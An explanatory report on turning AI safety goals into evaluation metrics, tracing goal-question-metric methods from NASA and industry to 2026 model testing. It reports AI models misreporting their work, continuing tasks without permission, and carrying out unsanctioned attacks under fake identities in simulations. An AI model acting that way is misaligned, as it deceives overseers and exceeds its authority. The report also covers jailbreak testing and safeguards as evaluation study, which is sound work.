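# Deriving Alignment Evaluation Metrics from Stated Safety Goals

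## What safety evaluations measure and where their goals come from

An AI safety evaluation is a test used to estimate how safe an AI system is. Most current evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that can use tools to browse the web, run code and send email. Developers test their own models before release, and outside organisations and government institutes test them too. An evaluation starts from a safety goal, a statement of what an AI system must not do, must not enable, or should reliably do. It produces numbers that people use to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold a model.

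The best-known kind of evaluation is the benchmark. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an exam in which evaluators grade different models' answers to the same fixed, curated set of questions. In an automated evaluation, software does the grading. The grader is often itself a language model, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Other evaluations involve people. Red-teamers try to persuade or trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

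An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with their scoring rules, that a developer or researcher publishes or uses together. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation suite. To test whether Astra obeys restrictions, OpenAI observed what it did after a monitor blocked one of its commands, after it encountered an access warning during simulated office work, and when it could cheat on a very hard hacking exercise by attacking the test equipment.

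### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for severe harm into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. An alignment evaluation tests how the model tends to behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to make a bioweapon but decline to explain it.

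TroubleshootingBench, from the Astra card, is a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI worries that a novice could use a model to make a known biological weapon, and it supposes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. So it asked scientists with PhDs to write out 52 procedures they had used, with three questions about each. In each question, a realistic mistake makes the experiment fail, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. Twelve other experts also took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.44%.

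OpenAI's Coding Deception is an example of an alignment evaluation. It tests whether a model reports truthfully on its work when it is able to. OpenAI chose programming tasks that tend to draw out dishonest reports, and the metric is how often the model's final message misleads the user, for instance by claiming to have run a check that it didn't. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra.

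Refusing a harmful request is a good outcome, but in a capability test a refusal hides what the model knows. OpenAI therefore also computes a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives a cautious upper bound on the model's capability. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the 80% threshold.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are hard to classify as either capability or alignment evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the things alignment evaluations should look for, but *Safe for Whom?* (2025) puts jailbreak tests, in which a tester words a request to get around the model's training, under capabilities. Classifying these tests as alignment evaluations fits the definitions better, because a model may refuse a request that it is able to carry out.

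In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' harmful tendencies, safety scores correlated with a widely used rating of general ability at only about 0.10, which gives little support to the idea that one kind of test could measure both ability and behaviour. The rating measures all-round quality rather than skill at anything dangerous, so the figure leaves open how specific hazardous skills relate to behaviour. Abilities and tendencies also need different mathematics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Tidler, Prunty and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard models of test scores assume that more ability always raises the chance of success. A tendency can be too strong or too weak, so the paper treats success as likely only inside an "ideal band". For example, a model with too little caution helps a poisoner, while one with too much turns away a chemistry student.

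### Where the goals come from

One source of stated safety goals is developers' risk frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act. A second source is published descriptions of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI turns the Model Spec's principles on teenage users into age-specific rules, which it then tests. A third source is laws and standards, such as the EU AI Act. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that several of the Act's provisions rely on benchmarks.

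Roughly speaking, dangerous-capability evaluations come from the frameworks, and alignment evaluations come from the descriptions of behaviour. Standards bodies have so far offered more guidance on how to run a test than on what its purpose should be. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance with three stages, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises as defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

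### Six steps from a goal to a decision

A construct is a property, such as honesty, that nobody can observe directly and that evaluators must infer from indicators. Coding Deception gives one indicator of honesty. OpenAI has another, in which it sets a task that calls for a web search, disables the search tool and counts how often the model fails to mention that the tool is disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol did about four times worse than Astra on the first indicator and about ten times worse on the second. These ratios are evidence about the difference in honesty between the two models but do not measure it directly.

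A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Safety testing can hardly avoid proxies because, as CSET remarks, nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model would help. Evaluators instead measure a step toward the harm, such as whether the model supplies accurate protocols or shortens the planning. OpenAI's 36.4% is one such proxy. The criterion in OpenAI's framework is whether a model gives meaningful help to novices, but the test compares the model's troubleshooting with that of experts.

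Deriving a metric from a stated safety goal takes six steps. Three of them have the same names as the parts of goal-question-metric, a software engineering method that allows only metrics used to answer a question about a stated goal. The right-hand column applies the steps to a deliberately simple example.

| Step | What it is | A simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | What the system must not do, must not enable, or should reliably do | The model should not give harmful help |
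| Question | Something about the goal that a test could answer | How often does the model help when a user asks for something harmful? |
| Construct | The unobservable property behind the question | The model's disposition to withhold harmful help |
| Task | A concrete situation in which evaluators watch the model | A set of harmful prompts |
| Metric | A rule that turns observed behaviour into a number or category | The refusal rate: the share of prompts that the model declines |
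| Decision | What someone does on the strength of the number | Release the model if the rate is high enough |

A construct's operationalisation is the choice of tasks and scoring rules that stand for it. Carro and colleagues warn that practitioners sometimes confuse the quality they want to judge with the metric they use to judge it, and then can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. Keeping the six steps separate guards against this confusion and makes it easier to see what is lost between them.

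Turning the goal into a question leaves out much of what the goal covers. "Harmful help" includes help that nobody openly asked for, such as in conversations where each message looks innocent and the purpose is clear only from the whole. The question in the table excludes these cases, which OpenAI tests separately. The question also doesn't account for excessive refusal. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score, so OpenAI also measures how often Astra refuses legitimate requests.

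A safety evaluation needs a definition of what counts as harmful, and in practice this comes from a written policy. OpenAI, for example, checks whether its policies disallow the response. Actual harm depends on more than the text of an answer. CSET gives the example of a test that shows a model can provide some piece of information, but not how easily a malicious user could have found it elsewhere on the internet. *Safe for Whom?* argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, and that an isolated prompt contains almost none of this information.

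No set of prompts covers everything people will type, so whoever picks the prompts decides what the score measures. OpenAI built its main set from realistic, difficult conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models still got wrong. Such a set is useful for comparing a new model with an old one, but its error rates don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers, as OpenAI warns.

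A refusal rate also ignores severity, so giving instructions for growing a pathogen counts the same as telling a cruel joke. It is also an average, and a high average can still leave a model vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a model refuses 99% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter rule, under which a model facing n attempts succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI's main metric for harmful requests is now a "safe completion rate", which a model can raise by giving a harmless answer as well as by declining.

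The last step, using a score to make a decision, requires judging how high is high enough and which version of the system the score describes. The second question arose when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a model for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, while variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. Users of the finished product would have met the perfect refusal rate, but the low rate also mattered because it showed that refusals depended almost entirely on the filters. After SecureBio reported the behaviour, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November.

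### Decisions that rested on evaluation results in 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's written definition of this level covers models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human guidance. OpenAI based its judgment on public benchmarks, internal tests and expert assessments, and the scores needed interpretation. For example, Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI thinks this result may be inflated because the model had already been exposed to some of the historical vulnerabilities. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, monitoring of everything the model does, and alignment tests that it must pass before staff may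 use it.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its alignment results. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that it did worse on alignment tests: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Japan Today).

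In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the decision but objected that a company under commercial pressure had set the bar and then judged its own model against it. The article also describes a disagreement over the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tests found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work inside the company. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations, in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, sometimes under fake identities it had created to deceive software developers. The institute also noted that the model often seemed aware of being in a simulation, which makes its behaviour there harder to interpret. Both groups were testing whether the model stays within its authority, but they chose different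 tasks.

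## The goal-question-metric method in software engineering

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute started from much the same goal but measured different things. In such cases, it helps to see how each group got from the goal to the measurement. Goal-question-metric (GQM) is a method for writing down those steps so that other people can inspect and challenge them. Its inventors meant it for ordinary software projects, with goals such as fewer faults or faster delivery.

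### Data collected without a purpose

GQM grew out of work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in the late 1970s. Goddard, the University of Maryland and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, had formed a joint Software Engineering Laboratory in 1976. According to NASA's *Software Measurement Guidebook*, the laboratory aimed to understand how Goddard developed software, measure the effects of different methods and tools, and adopt the ones that worked. Most researchers at the time studied software projects after they had ended, using whatever documents remained, and often found that critical information was missing.

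Goddard's programmers kept changing their flight-dynamics software, and Victor Basili of the University of Maryland and David Weiss of the Naval Research Laboratory wanted to know whether the changes had a pattern that developers could anticipate. In his foreword to van Solingen and Berghout's *The Goal/Question/Metric Method* (1999), Basili recalls that writing down goals kept them focused on the important issues, and that turning the goals into questions suggested which metrics were relevant.

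Basili and Weiss (1982), in *A Methodology for Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data*, called their approach goal-directed data collection. They gathered data as changes to the software happened and checked it by interviewing the people who supplied it. In the 1984 version of the work, they report that as much as half of the data might be wrong without these checks, so a clear purpose didn't make the data accurate. The three levels of goal, question and metric appear in Basili (1985), *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Methodology*, where quantifiable questions specify which metrics to collect.

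Companies had the same trouble as NASA. Schlumberger's petrol-station division first chose its software metrics from international quality standards and the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale for how disciplined an organisation's software development is. Van Solingen and Berghout, whose book draws on this experience, report that the division collected data nobody used and lacked data it needed. It then switched to GQM.

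### The goal template

A GQM goal has five parts, which the table illustrates with a goal from a Schlumberger programme that studied a payment and site-control system for petrol stations.

| Part | What it settles | Schlumberger's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which product or process to analyse | The delivered product and the development process |
| Purpose | What the analysis is for | Understanding |
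| Quality focus | Which property of the object matters | Reliability and its causes |
| Viewpoint | Who will see and interpret the data | The project team |
| Environment | The setting of the measurement | "Project A", which lasted two years and had a team of five |

The purpose of measurement affects how much a team has to know. To understand a process, the team must find out which variables are at work. To control the process, the team must also know how those variables relate to each other, and to improve it, the team must be able to change them. Van Solingen and Berghout therefore treat understanding, control and improvement as successive stages, and Project A began with understanding.

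The viewpoint can change what a goal means. *Goals Workshop Introduction* (2022), a set of training slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gives productivity as an example. Better productivity means more lines of code per hour to a software engineer, meeting the schedule to a manager, and a higher return on investment to the corporation. A team that left the viewpoint blank could satisfy one of the three while believing it had satisfied them all. *Technology Package for the Goal Question Metric Paradigm* (Differding, Hoisl and Lott, 1996) points out that naming the viewpoint also lets a team settle who may see the data before it collects any.

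### Questions, hypotheses and metrics

The next step is to find out what the goal means to the people who know the work. In the full version of the method, a small GQM team, separate from the developers, interviews each developer alone so that colleagues don't influence each other's answers. The interviewer records the answers on an abstraction sheet, a single page with four quadrants.

For Project A's reliability goal, the quality focus quadrant lists what the developers would count, such as failures by severity and faults by module. (A failure is the product misbehaving, and a fault is the code defect that causes it.) The second quadrant holds baseline hypotheses, the developers' estimates of the results. In the book's example, they expected 60% of failures to be minor, 30% major and 10% fatal. The third lists variation factors, which might change the numbers, such as how thoroughly the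 team reviews its code. The fourth gives each factor's expected effect. The developers predicted that more reviewing would leave fewer minor failures to find after release.

Writing the estimates down in advance makes it hard for people to decide later that they knew the result all along. When the data differ from an estimate, the team has to look for the reason. Differding and colleagues say that if people can't give any baseline for the sheet, the team's model of the quality is either unsuitable or "entirely fictitious". They also require each predicted effect to be testable, and they drop a variation factor if nobody can say precisely what it would do.

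The GQM team then groups the points raised in the interviews into questions at a middle level of abstraction. If a question is too broad, nobody can tell which data would answer it, and if it is too narrow, the answer reveals little about the goal. *Bridging the Gap Between Business Strategy and Software Development* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) uses the goal of improving how promptly a team handles change requests, as seen by the project manager. One question is how fast the team handles requests now. The metrics for this question are the average time per request, the standard deviation, and the percentage of requests that exceed an upper limit. The other two metrics are needed because the average could look fine even if a few requests waited for months.

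Every metric must have a written rationale, made up of the questions that connect it to the goal. Differding and colleagues also forbid teams from inventing goals and questions to fit metrics they already have. This is probably the hardest of their rules to follow, because most organisations that adopt GQM already collect some metrics.

A team can check its list of metrics against a model of how the work is really done. The Project A team skipped this check and left the testing phase out of its plan. As a result, it could not fully analyse how faults were found, which bears directly on reliability.

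### Collection and interpretation

Before full data collection begins, one or two developers try out the forms for a day or two. The GQM team then checks forms as they come in, preferably every day, and stores the results. Every six to eight weeks, the developers meet for about two hours to look at 15 to 20 charts, each of which should help to answer one of the questions. They now reason upwards, using the data to answer the questions and the answers to judge whether the team has reached the goal.

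The developers interpret the data in these feedback sessions. The GQM team may offer other explanations but should not draw the conclusions, because it knows less about the work. Van Solingen and Berghout add that discussion should focus on the group's performance rather than any individual's, and that the developers own the data and decide what higher management sees. People who fear that data will be used against them have a reason to supply inaccurate data, so these rules protect the data as well as the staff. The rules suit a team that is trying to improve its own work, but they would suit a release decision much less well, because the people with the most to lose from a bad result would also decide what it meant. Jackson objected on similar grounds to OpenAI judging its own model.

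The goal also limits what a team may conclude. Project A's developers concluded that structured code reviews would have missed most of the fatal failures that testing found. Van Solingen and Berghout warn against relying on this conclusion, because the programme was not designed to measure how well reviews work and the conclusion contradicted published research.

### AT&T's code inspections

In a code inspection, engineers read a program looking for faults. AT&T used GQM to decide how to measure its inspections, and Fenton's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* (1999) reproduces the result from a 1994 article by Barnard and Price. KLOC stands for a thousand lines of code. The figures for effort, faults, rates and lines inspected are averages.

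| Goal | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What do inspections cost? | Effort per KLOC; reinspection percentage |
| Plan | How long do they take in calendar time? | Effort per KLOC; total KLOC |
| Monitor and control | How good is the software that was inspected? | Faults found per KLOC; inspection rate; preparation rate |
| Monitor and control | How closely did staff keep to the procedures? | Inspection rate; preparation rate; lines inspected; reinspection percentage |
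| Monitor and control | What is the current status of inspections? | Total KLOC |
| Improve | How effective are inspections? | Defect removal efficiency; faults found per KLOC; inspection rate; preparation rate; lines inspected |
| Improve | How productive are inspections? | Effort per fault found; inspection rate; preparation rate; lines inspected |

The table has three goals, seven questions and 21 links between a question and a metric, but only nine distinct metrics. The inspection rate and the preparation rate each help answer four questions. Because the goals share so many metrics, removing a goal eliminates few of them. Without the monitoring goal, AT&T would still have needed all nine metrics for the other two goals. Without the improvement goal, it could have dropped only defect removal efficiency (the share of existing defects that inspections catch) and effort per fault.

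The questions also determine how to interpret a metric. Suppose inspectors find twice as many faults per thousand lines as they did last year. This looks like bad news for the question about software quality, because the code seems to contain more faults, but good news for the question about effectiveness, because the inspectors seem to be catching more. The inspection and preparation rates help to tell which explanation is right. If the inspectors worked at the same pace and prepared just as carefully, worse code is the more likely explanation. A list of the nine metrics without the questions would not show these two interpretations or how to choose between them.

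The metrics in this example are not enough to answer some of the questions, however. AT&T asked how much calendar time inspections take, but neither metric listed for that question measures calendar time. Multiplying effort per KLOC by total KLOC gives total effort, and a hundred hours of effort might take three days or three months, depending on how many people are available and how long the code waits for them. Similarly, the amount of code inspected so far answers the question about status only for someone who knows how much there is to inspect. Each metric is tied to a question, as GQM requires, but the basic method does not require anyone to check that the metrics are enough to answer it.

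### What the extensions add

Several later methods follow the same order as GQM but add steps where GQM relies on the user's judgment. Briand, Morasca and Basili (2002), in *An Operational Process for Goal-Driven Definition of Measures*, focus on how to turn a concept such as "size" or "complexity" into a number. Their version, GQM/MEDEA, replaces the questions with hypotheses about how one attribute affects another.

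Their running example is a company that wants to predict how much effort a project will take. The hypothesis is that larger products need more effort. Before choosing a measure of size, the analysts write down the mathematical properties that any such measure should have. One might be additivity, which means that if modules A and B have no code in common, then size(A and B together) = size(A) + size(B). Lines of code have this property. The analysts choose a measure of effort in the same way and settle on staff-months. They then express the hypothesis as a specific curve, such as E = aS^b, where E is effort, S is size, and a and b are constants estimated from past projects. If the data don't fit, then the hypothesis, the choice of curve or one of the measures is wrong. Hypotheses in GQM/MEDEA are therefore part of the case for the measure, whereas those on the abstraction sheet in ordinary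 GQM mainly help the team to learn.

The Software Engineering Institute adds an indicator, usually a graph or table, between GQM's questions and measures. People sketch it before they have any data. If the goal is better product quality, they might draw a chart of the defects customers report each week after delivery, with a line at the highest number they would accept. They use a template to record the calculation, the assumptions and how to read the chart. To draw the line, they have to decide what would count as success, whereas in basic GQM they can postpone this until they have results.

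Practical Software Measurement, which the US Department of Defense developed, also ends in indicators but starts from an information need, something a manager must know to make a decision. Its *Measurement Information Model* starts with base measures, each of which captures one attribute, such as hours worked. Derived measures combine these. Productivity, for example, relates the amount of software to the hours spent on it. An indicator adds decision criteria, which are thresholds or targets that show when someone should act or investigate. The model recommends standardising the base measures, which stay useful for a long time, and letting the indicators change with the decisions. The term "measurement construct" can mislead, because in the model it means the whole specification of what to measure and how to combine it. What psychologists call a construct is closer to the model's "measurable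 concept".

GQM+Strategies connects a project's measurement goals to the wider organisation's goals, which Basili and colleagues observe that GQM does not do. In their example, a company wants more satisfied customers and chooses more reliable products as its strategy. The software department decides that its best contribution is to let fewer defects reach customers, which requires better system testing. Only then does it set a measurement goal, which is to track how many defects reach customers. The company also records its assumptions at each level, such as the belief that its customers care about reliability. If defects fall but satisfaction doesn't rise, it can re-examine that assumption instead of concluding that the testers failed.

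### When the data do not exist

A method that starts with goals can easily produce questions for which an organisation has no data. ABB Automation Products, a maker of industrial control systems in Malmö, had this problem when it used GQM to describe how it checked its software. Olsson and Runeson (2001), in *V-GQM*, report that the plan had 20 questions and 16 metrics. The company could collect four of the metrics only partly or not at all, and five questions went without a proper answer. For example, staff did not record their hours in enough detail to show how long each phase took, and the company had no system for classifying defects.

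Ram, Rodriguez and Oivo (2018), in *Software Process Measurement and Related Challenges in Agile Software Development*, met the same obstacle in 12 GQM workshops with 19 practitioners across four companies. Missing data was one of the two main problems. Sometimes the company lacked a tool, and sometimes collecting the data would have required developers to change how they worked. One participant expected that recording every bug formally would "waste developer's time hugely". The other main problem was that people doubted whether the metrics would lead to any action, even where they had the data.

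Defenders of GQM can reply that the gaps are worth knowing about. If ABB had begun with its existing records, it would probably never have asked how much time each phase took, and so would not have learned that it lacked the data to answer. Teams can also find such gaps earlier. The Software Engineering Institute has them mark each item of data as available or not before they write the measurement plan, and a trial of the forms can also show what is missing.

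V-GQM, Olsson and Runeson's extension, deals with the problem after a study ends. The analysts sort the study's metrics into those they couldn't collect, those that yielded more data than planned, those that could answer further questions, and those that simply served their purpose. They then revise the questions and the goal for the next study. At ABB, the defect records showed roughly when each phase of the project had taken place, which partly made up for the poor time sheets. The analysts decided that full reporting of effort would cost too much and proposed instead that defect reports name the faulty component.

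This is a reasonable answer for an organisation that will repeat the study, but it relaxes the rule against working backwards, since some of the new questions come from existing metrics. Olsson and Runeson themselves warn that a company that uses a project-planning tool might seem to have a mature planning process when it doesn't. The rule exists to prevent that kind of inference.

### Costs, benefits and abandoned programmes

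The best effort figures come from van Solingen and Berghout, who used six GQM programmes to derive a typical case with one goal, ten engineers and five feedback sessions over about a year. Such a programme takes 512 person-hours in an organisation that already knows the method and 1,146 in one using it for the first time. In the routine case, preparing and holding the feedback sessions takes 350 of the 512 hours. Defining and collecting the metrics therefore takes less work than interpreting them. Effort also rises quickly with the number of goals, and van Solingen and Berghout consider three a practical maximum.

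In the routine case, the engineers spend less than 1% of their working time on the programme, but this excludes the GQM team, which does 70% of the work. If each engineer works 1,600 hours a year, the total effort, including the GQM team's, equals about 3% of the ten engineers' time, or 7% the first time. These figures are roughly in line with the 4–8% that Fenton's *Successes and failures* (1999) reports as the usual overhead of software metrics, with or without GQM.

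Over two years, Project A's team gathered more than 4,000 data points and discussed them in eleven feedback sessions. The team learned that its engineers had found 55% of all failures and the separate test group 25%, but the test group had found half of the minor ones. The team took this as a reason to keep independent testing. It also found that tests with novice users were very effective, and another project adopted them at once. In a different Schlumberger programme, developers measured how often colleagues interrupted them and changed their habits. Interruptions fell significantly, and productivity rose enough for the company to calculate the saving.

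People based these decisions on data, but nobody ran a comparison that could show what GQM contributed. Project A's organisation had tried measurement before and failed, and it suspected that unclear goals were to blame. When it tried again with GQM, it also had a dedicated team, training, and regular meetings at which developers discussed faults. Any of these might have helped even with quite different metrics.

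SIA, the company that runs Italy's interbank network, planned a before-and-after comparison to find out whether its new system for tracking software versions and changes worked. *A Case Study of Evaluating Configuration Management Practices with Goal-Oriented Measurement* (Cugola, Fuggetta and colleagues, 1997) describes how managers and consultants drew up five measurement goals and kept two to limit the cost. SIA then had to cut back the "before" measurements, because the old procedures were so unstable that the data meant different things in different teams. The programme still produced useful findings. A release that made a single change required edits to nine modules on average, while grouping changes together reduced this to four modules per change. But SIA could not show that the new system had improved anything, and the study did not attempt to test GQM itself.

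Ram and colleagues studied more companies, four in all, but reported no results because the companies were still putting their metrics into use when the study appeared. The study does show that GQM doesn't guarantee a short list of metrics. The workshops, together with an earlier round, yielded 132, although Basili and colleagues say that GQM usually produces fewer metrics than goals.

Nobody seems to know how many measurement programmes fail. The Software Engineering Institute's slides say that two thirds fail within 12 to 18 months, mostly for organisational reasons, but give no source. Van Solingen and Berghout hypothesise that managers abandon many programmes because they see no benefit. They state more firmly that a programme run entirely by developers usually stops as soon as a deadline approaches, so they want a separate GQM team. *Successes and failures* also lists measurement among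 the first activities dropped when a project runs late, and finds almost no convincing accounts of long-term benefits from metrics.

The evidence for GQM has been slow to improve. *Business impact, benefit, and cost of applying GQM in industry* (Birk, Van Solingen and Järvinen, 1998) noted many success stories about measurement but little knowledge of how it interacts with the rest of a business. Years later, *A Follow-Up Reflection on Software Process Improvement ROI* (van Solingen) found that the number of studies with figures on the financial return from improving software processes had hardly grown. Isolating the effect of GQM would require giving similar teams the same budget and meetings, letting only some of them choose their metrics with GQM, and comparing the decisions that followed. None of these studies does so. They show that teams can carry out the method and often find it useful,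 but not that it picks better metrics than an experienced engineer with a standard list.

### The missing test of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended property. Briand and colleagues call it key to the validity of an experiment but admit that "few guidelines exist to address that issue". This is a large gap in a method for choosing metrics, because a written rationale explains why someone wanted a metric, but the metric may still measure something else.

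GQM/MEDEA only partly closes the gap. Its mathematical checks can rule out a bad measure of size, but many measures will pass them. Its empirical checks show whether a measure predicts something of interest. Briand and colleagues describe their two cases, on satellite software and on control systems for hydroelectric plants, as correlational field studies, and a measure can predict well in such a study because it is a proxy for another property.

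In Project A, for example, the developers measured the complexity of each module by counting the logical paths through it. More complex modules had more faults for their length, and the team concluded that complexity was a cause of faults. But longer modules also had more faults for their length, and the long modules were the complex ones. One module of 4,560 lines scored 624 for complexity, while another of 450 lines scored 8. Across 15 modules, the correlation between length and complexity was about 0.92. The team could therefore hardly tell whether its metric reflected complexity or just length, and GQM had no step that required anyone to check. Cem Kaner and Walter Bond later proposed ten questions for examining a metric in this way.

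## Writing a safety goal so that it can be measured

An evaluator can't check whether a metric measures the right thing until someone has specified what it should measure. Developers' published safety goals often name a danger or a virtue but leave out details the evaluator needs, such as who is using the model and what to compare it with. To turn a safety goal into a measurement goal, the evaluator has to fill in all five parts of the GQM template.

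### Five published goals in the template

Anthropic publishes its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest in December. The policy has separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in November its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed models against the High and Critical levels.

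The table also includes two goals that are not thresholds. One is an aim for training, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The other, from Anthropic's safety roadmap, is a target for bug bounties, in which Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces the target.

| Goal | Object | Purpose | Quality focus | Viewpoint | Environment |
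|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | AI systems | Deciding which protections to apply | Ability to "significantly help" someone make and use a weapon. Open: compared with what | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | People with basic technical backgrounds. Open: time, tools, safeguards on or off |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | AI systems | Deciding which protections to apply | Ability to replace a world-leading specialist, compared with the best AI models of 2023 | The same two people | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Open: time, safeguards on or off |
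| Critical cybersecurity capability (OpenAI) | A model | Deciding which safeguards it needs | Ability to exploit unknown flaws in "many" systems, or to plan and carry out novel attacks. Open: how many | OpenAI. Open: who within it | Well-defended targets. Open: tools, budget, number of attempts |
| Honesty (OpenAI) | OpenAI's most capable models | Guiding training | Being "more honest" about actions, capabilities and limitations. Open: than what | Open | Open |
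| Finding jailbreaks (Anthropic) | A method of attacking Anthropic's own filters | Tracking progress on a public target | Whether it "matches or exceeds" all bug-bounty participants together | Anthropic, in a report | Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, by 1 January 2027 |

A few definitions make one of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds much easier to measure than the other. For known weapons, Anthropic asks about help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree, but doesn't say what they would have without the model. They might have a search engine, a textbook or last year's chatbot, and the model would add a different amount in each case. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes the team, says the team would otherwise have to recruit hundreds of specialists, and suggests a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline.

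A fixed baseline matters because a moving one can hide a large change. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by four percentage points over the previous one. An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor will never find a rise of more than four points, even though the total rise is twenty.

Evaluators use different comparisons in practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common assessments. One compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release. Another tests for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The third is an uplift study in which people carry out a simulated attack. All three are compatible with Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but they could lead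 to different conclusions about the same model.

The environment is the least complete part of OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal, or if it meets the condition about unknown flaws "without human intervention". When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, it said the model could find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. This description is looser, because someone who picks the targets and checks the model's progress once a day is intervening but isn't guiding each step.

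Evaluators also need to know from the goal whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. SecureBio's results for Astra were nearly opposite in these two conditions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' frameworks list the safeguards a model needs once it has a dangerous capability, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards.

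Who judges the evidence can also depend partly on the kind of argument a company makes. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether it is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other companies' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, must approve it too.

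The jailbreak target comes closest to a complete measurement goal. Anthropic built an automated attacker, compared it with the bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026, and recorded the target as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The wording still leaves room for dispute. The goal in the roadmap was a method that "matches or exceeds" the bounty participants, whereas the goal in the Responsible Scaling Policy is one that performs better than they do, so a tie would have met only the first. The target was easier to specify than the weapons thresholds because it concerns an attack method rather than safety itself. Anthropic hopes eventually to stay ahead of large, state-sponsored teams, but a method could outperform every bounty participant and still miss what such a team would find.

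### Goals that describe an absence

Many safety goals require that something not happen. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems "will not carry out sabotage" that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Tests that find no sabotage cannot show that a developer has met this goal, however many are run, though a single act of such sabotage would show that it has failed.

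Tests can only put an upper bound on how often the unwanted behaviour is likely to occur. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 trials with no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and an agent that did a million similar tasks could misbehave in 10,000 of them.

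This limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for Astra. But in its own simulations, the AI Security Institute saw Astra carry out unsanctioned attacks. The 0% is good evidence of improvement on that kind of task, but much weaker evidence that Astra stays within its authority everywhere.

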